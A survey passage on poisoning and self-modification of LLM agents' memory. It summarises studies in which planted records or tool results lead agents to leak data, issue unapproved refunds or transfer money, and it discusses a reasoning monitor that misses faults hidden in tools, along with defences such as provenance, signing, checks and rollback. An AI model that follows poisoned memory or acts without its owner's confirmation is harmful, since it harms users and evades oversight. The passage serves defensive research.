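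They also let a customer-service agent build its own history over 100 simulated conversations, and tested it on ten requests after every ten conversations. It behaved steadily until the test at conversation 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This was a single small experiment, but it suggests that one bad record can be enough to make an agent unsafe.

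### Did the agent's own changes cause the failure?

An agent that fails after changing its memory might have failed anyway. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this by comparing each agent with an otherwise identical agent that couldn't change itself. Both worked as personal assistants for a fictional user with 89 linked files, including emails, calendars and health records.

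In each of 48 sequences, two agents first carried out five ordinary tasks, such as collecting the details needed for a medical appointment. One agent could use the feedback to revise either its operating rules, its memory or its tools, while its twin could not. The researchers then prevented further changes and gave both agents five tasks that tested safety, each of which an agent could complete without doing harm. They attributed a failure to the first agent's changes only if the twin stayed safe and a judge model traced the failure to an earlier change, with a score of at least 4 out of 5.

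With three language models, the changing agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (44 per cent), while their twins failed none. They also completed more tasks, 47 per cent compared with 36. However, the researchers had revised the tasks to find cases where only the changing agent failed, so the twins' lack of failures largely reflects how the tasks were chosen.

The results for all the task versions tested are more informative. The changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), and their twins failed 833 (24 per cent). Only the changing agent failed in 514 pairs, and only the twin failed in 242. Agents behave somewhat randomly, so one can fail where an identical agent succeeds. If two identical agents each failed a quarter of the time, independently, the first alone would fail in 19 per cent of pairs. A single pair therefore can't show that the change caused a failure, but the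 272 extra pairs in which only the changing agent failed are strong evidence that the changes did harm on these tasks.

Changes to tools caused failures in 56 per cent of the selected tests, changes to operating rules in 39 per cent, and changes to memory in 37 per cent. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if asked, and later used it where it should have hidden them automatically.

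Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read the agent's reasoning before the agent acted. For Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of failures that came from rules or memory, but only 55 per cent of those from tools, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

### Planting false successes

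An attacker can create the false record deliberately. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes this as manipulating the text an agent's model works from, either in a single conversation or through the agent's memory.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records of successful tasks in the memory of a data-analysis agent that used GPT-4o. The attacker could give the agent a document to read but couldn't edit its memory directly. The document contained code that, when the agent ran it, built a store of 100 ordinary records and 10 false ones. The false records presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks on data, as approved practice.

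The researchers then made 12 ordinary requests. The agent retrieved 48 records in total, and 23 of them (47.9 per cent) were false, although false records made up only 9 per cent of the store. The attacker had worded the false records to resemble common requests. The agent also searched both by shared words and by meaning, and a false record had to match in only one of these ways to be retrieved.

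This experiment measured what the agent retrieved, not what it did afterwards. It also assumed that the agent would run code from a document it had been given to read. An attacker who can make an agent do that could cause harm without altering its memory.

### Five memory systems under the same attack

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested in a simulated environment whether poisoning an agent's memory could change its later actions. The attacker could only add text to one tool result, such as an email. The agent then did ordinary tasks in new sessions, so the text could affect them only through memory. The attacker's goals included getting the agent to transfer $10 and to recommend a particular hotel.

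The researchers compared five memory systems in 93 sequences of related tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna. They tried a plain version of the attacker's text and a version that another model had refined for each memory system through practice runs. The last two columns show how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in later tasks.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Retrieved in later tasks (refined text) | Later tasks affected (plain text) | Later tasks affected (refined text) |
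|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 93% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | A network of people, things and facts | 31% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | Several levels, one always in the prompt | 72% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full sessions | 93% | 20% | 30% |

Graphiti almost always stored the poison, because it kept whole sessions, but often didn't pass it on. Its searches returned only facts about how things were related, which could leave out the attacker's instruction. Mem0 offered some protection at the storage stage, because its fact extraction dropped the plain text in about four runs in ten. Such protection may depend on the model. Letta's figure fell from 46 to 15 per cent with GLM-5.3-Flash, even though that agent retrieved the poison in every later task.

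The poison also spread to other memory entries, because an agent that followed the instruction might store a record of having done so, or the memory system might merge the instruction into an older entry. Of the later tasks that retrieved the refined poison, 37 to 63 per cent, depending on the system, retrieved entries that the system had written or altered after the first session. Deleting only the original entry would not have removed them.

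In longer sequences that mixed different kinds of work, the effect weakened over time in four systems. In Letta, it stayed at around 15 per cent of tasks even after more than 30 tasks, probably because part of Letta's memory is always in the prompt. The poison had less effect when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. It then affected at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and none with Letta, but with Memora it still worked at least once in 45 per cent of runs. *MemoryDojo* does not test any defences.

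### Poisoning a personal agent with real accounts

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, attacked a live copy of OpenClaw, the personal agent from the previous section. The agent had access to a Gmail account, the payment service Stripe in test mode and the files on a computer, all under the researchers' control. They divided its stored state into knowledge (facts and habits), identity (its rules and its owner's profile) and capability (skills, which can include programs). They poisoned one part at a time and then made a request that could lead to harm, such as leaking a passport scan or deleting emails. They counted an attack as successful if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

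| Part poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

In one knowledge attack, a false note that the owner regularly issued refunds in batches led the agent to issue them without asking. Without the note, it had treated the same request as unusual. Skills were dangerous because a program inside a skill can run without the model reading its code, so the model has no chance to reject it.

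These figures show what can happen once an attacker has access to the agent. The researchers planted false knowledge and identity entries by messaging the agent, and assumed that the owner would install the malicious skill. In half of the knowledge tests, they put the false information earlier in the same conversation, so those tests didn't involve lasting memory. Malicious skills are a real problem, though. Wang, Tu and colleagues cite two security companies that found them on ClawHub, where people share skills for OpenClaw.

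Success rates also don't always reflect how much damage an attack does. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing among the same set of false memories. Choosing those most likely to succeed raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points over a random choice, but the share of task requirements that the agent failed to meet rose by only 1.3 points. Choosing for damage increased that share by 10 points.

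### Memory compared with weights

| | Stored memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of attack | Can work on the next similar task | Has to wait for the next update, hours or months away |
| Users affected | One owner, or everyone who shares the store | Usually everyone who uses the model |
| Inspection | People can read the entries | People have to test the model's behaviour |
| Undoing | Delete the entry and its copies, or restore an old store | Return to an earlier version or retrain |

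Corrupting an agent's memory takes far less false feedback than corrupting a model's weights. The wag attack on a chatbot's weights used 200 votes, whereas one tool result was enough in *MemoryDojo*. But when each user's agent has a private memory, an attacker who wants to reach many users has to poison each memory, for example through a web page that many agents read. A shared store removes this obstacle. In *MemoryGraft*, the false records went into a store that other users' agents would also load.

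Reading the entries doesn't always expose the problem. The shop's record is accurate, since the agent did pay and the customer was pleased, but the agent draws the wrong lesson from it. Zou and colleagues also proved that if two false entries would lead to the same observable behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour alone which one caused it. To find out, the operator has to intervene, for instance by rerunning the task without one of the entries. Because an agent's behaviour varies randomly between runs, this takes several runs with the entry and several without.

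### Recording where an entry came from

Each memory entry should record the task it came from, the source of its information and the older entries the agent had read at the time. If a web page turns out to be malicious, the operator can find every entry that came from it and every entry the agent wrote after reading one of those.

This list can quickly grow too long. If the shop's agent reads five records before each task, hundreds of later records may soon trace back to the false one, most of them harmless. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou kept such lists for their analysis and note that an entry's presence in the prompt doesn't prove that it influenced the agent.

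Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign each record with a secret key after its environment confirms that the task succeeded, and ignore unsigned records. They did not test this. Signing should block records created outside the agent, but if the agent is tricked into paying a late refund and the customer's rating counts as confirmation, the agent will sign the false record itself.

### Checking a success before storing it

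The shop would do better to check each refund against its 30-day rule than to rely on the customer's rating. The quality of such checks matters a great deal. Xiong and colleagues' experiments used an accurate check, which compared each result with the known answer, and a cheaper one, which had a language model judge it.

| Agent | No new records | Store everything | Language model checks | Accurate check |
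|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Network security | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

With the language model's checks, the driving agent did worse than if it had learned nothing new.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) uses stored experience to protect an agent. After each task, a judge model reads everything the agent did. If the agent caused harm, the system turns the failure into a warning for similar tasks. On one benchmark, this cut the success rate of prompt injection from 49 to 0.42 per cent, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. The judge was the same model as the agent, used separately, so an attack that fools one may fool the other. A mistaken warning would probably make the agent too cautious, which is usually less dangerous than storing a failure as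 a success.

Wang, Tu and colleagues tested checks at two other points. A safety checklist before each action reduced the success of knowledge attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 89.2 to 17.5 per cent, but skill attacks still succeeded 63.8 per cent of the time. They also told agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their knowledge or identity files. Across the four models, this cut the share of malicious changes that got through from 87 to 5 per cent, but it also blocked at least 86 per cent of legitimate changes, so the agents almost stopped learning. Owners could approve the legitimate changes themselves, but they would have to read every request.

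### Expiry and rollback

Deleting records that the agent rarely uses saves space. It shrank the hospital agent's store from 1,881 records to 379, and accuracy fell by only one percentage point. But this kind of deletion is a poor defence against false records, because attackers design them to be retrieved often. An age limit would eventually remove the original false record, but any copies would outlast it because they are newer.

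Xiong and colleagues also deleted records that had led to bad results. With accurate checks, this raised the hospital agent's accuracy from 39 to 43 per cent. With the language model's checks, it lowered the network-security agent's accuracy from 61 to 53 per cent, because the checks sometimes removed useful records. In the shop, using customer ratings to decide which records to delete would remove the refusals and keep the refunds.

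Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose an agent that keeps its records but works out rules for each task when needed and then discards them. Averaged over nine combinations of models and benchmarks, it succeeded in 59.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 49 per cent for an agent that kept its rules. Discarding the rules prevents a bad one from passing directly from one task to the next, though a false record can still mislead the agent.

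To roll back an agent, the operator saves regular snapshots of its whole store of records and restores one from before the poisoning. This removes the poisoned record and any copies of it, but also everything useful the agent has learned since, so the operator needs to know when the trouble began. Shao and colleagues tested their customer-service agent regularly and narrowed its sudden collapse to ten conversations, few enough for someone to read. If the shop tested its agent as often, it could restore the last good snapshot and add back the harmless records. It would still have to recover any refunds the agent had already paid.
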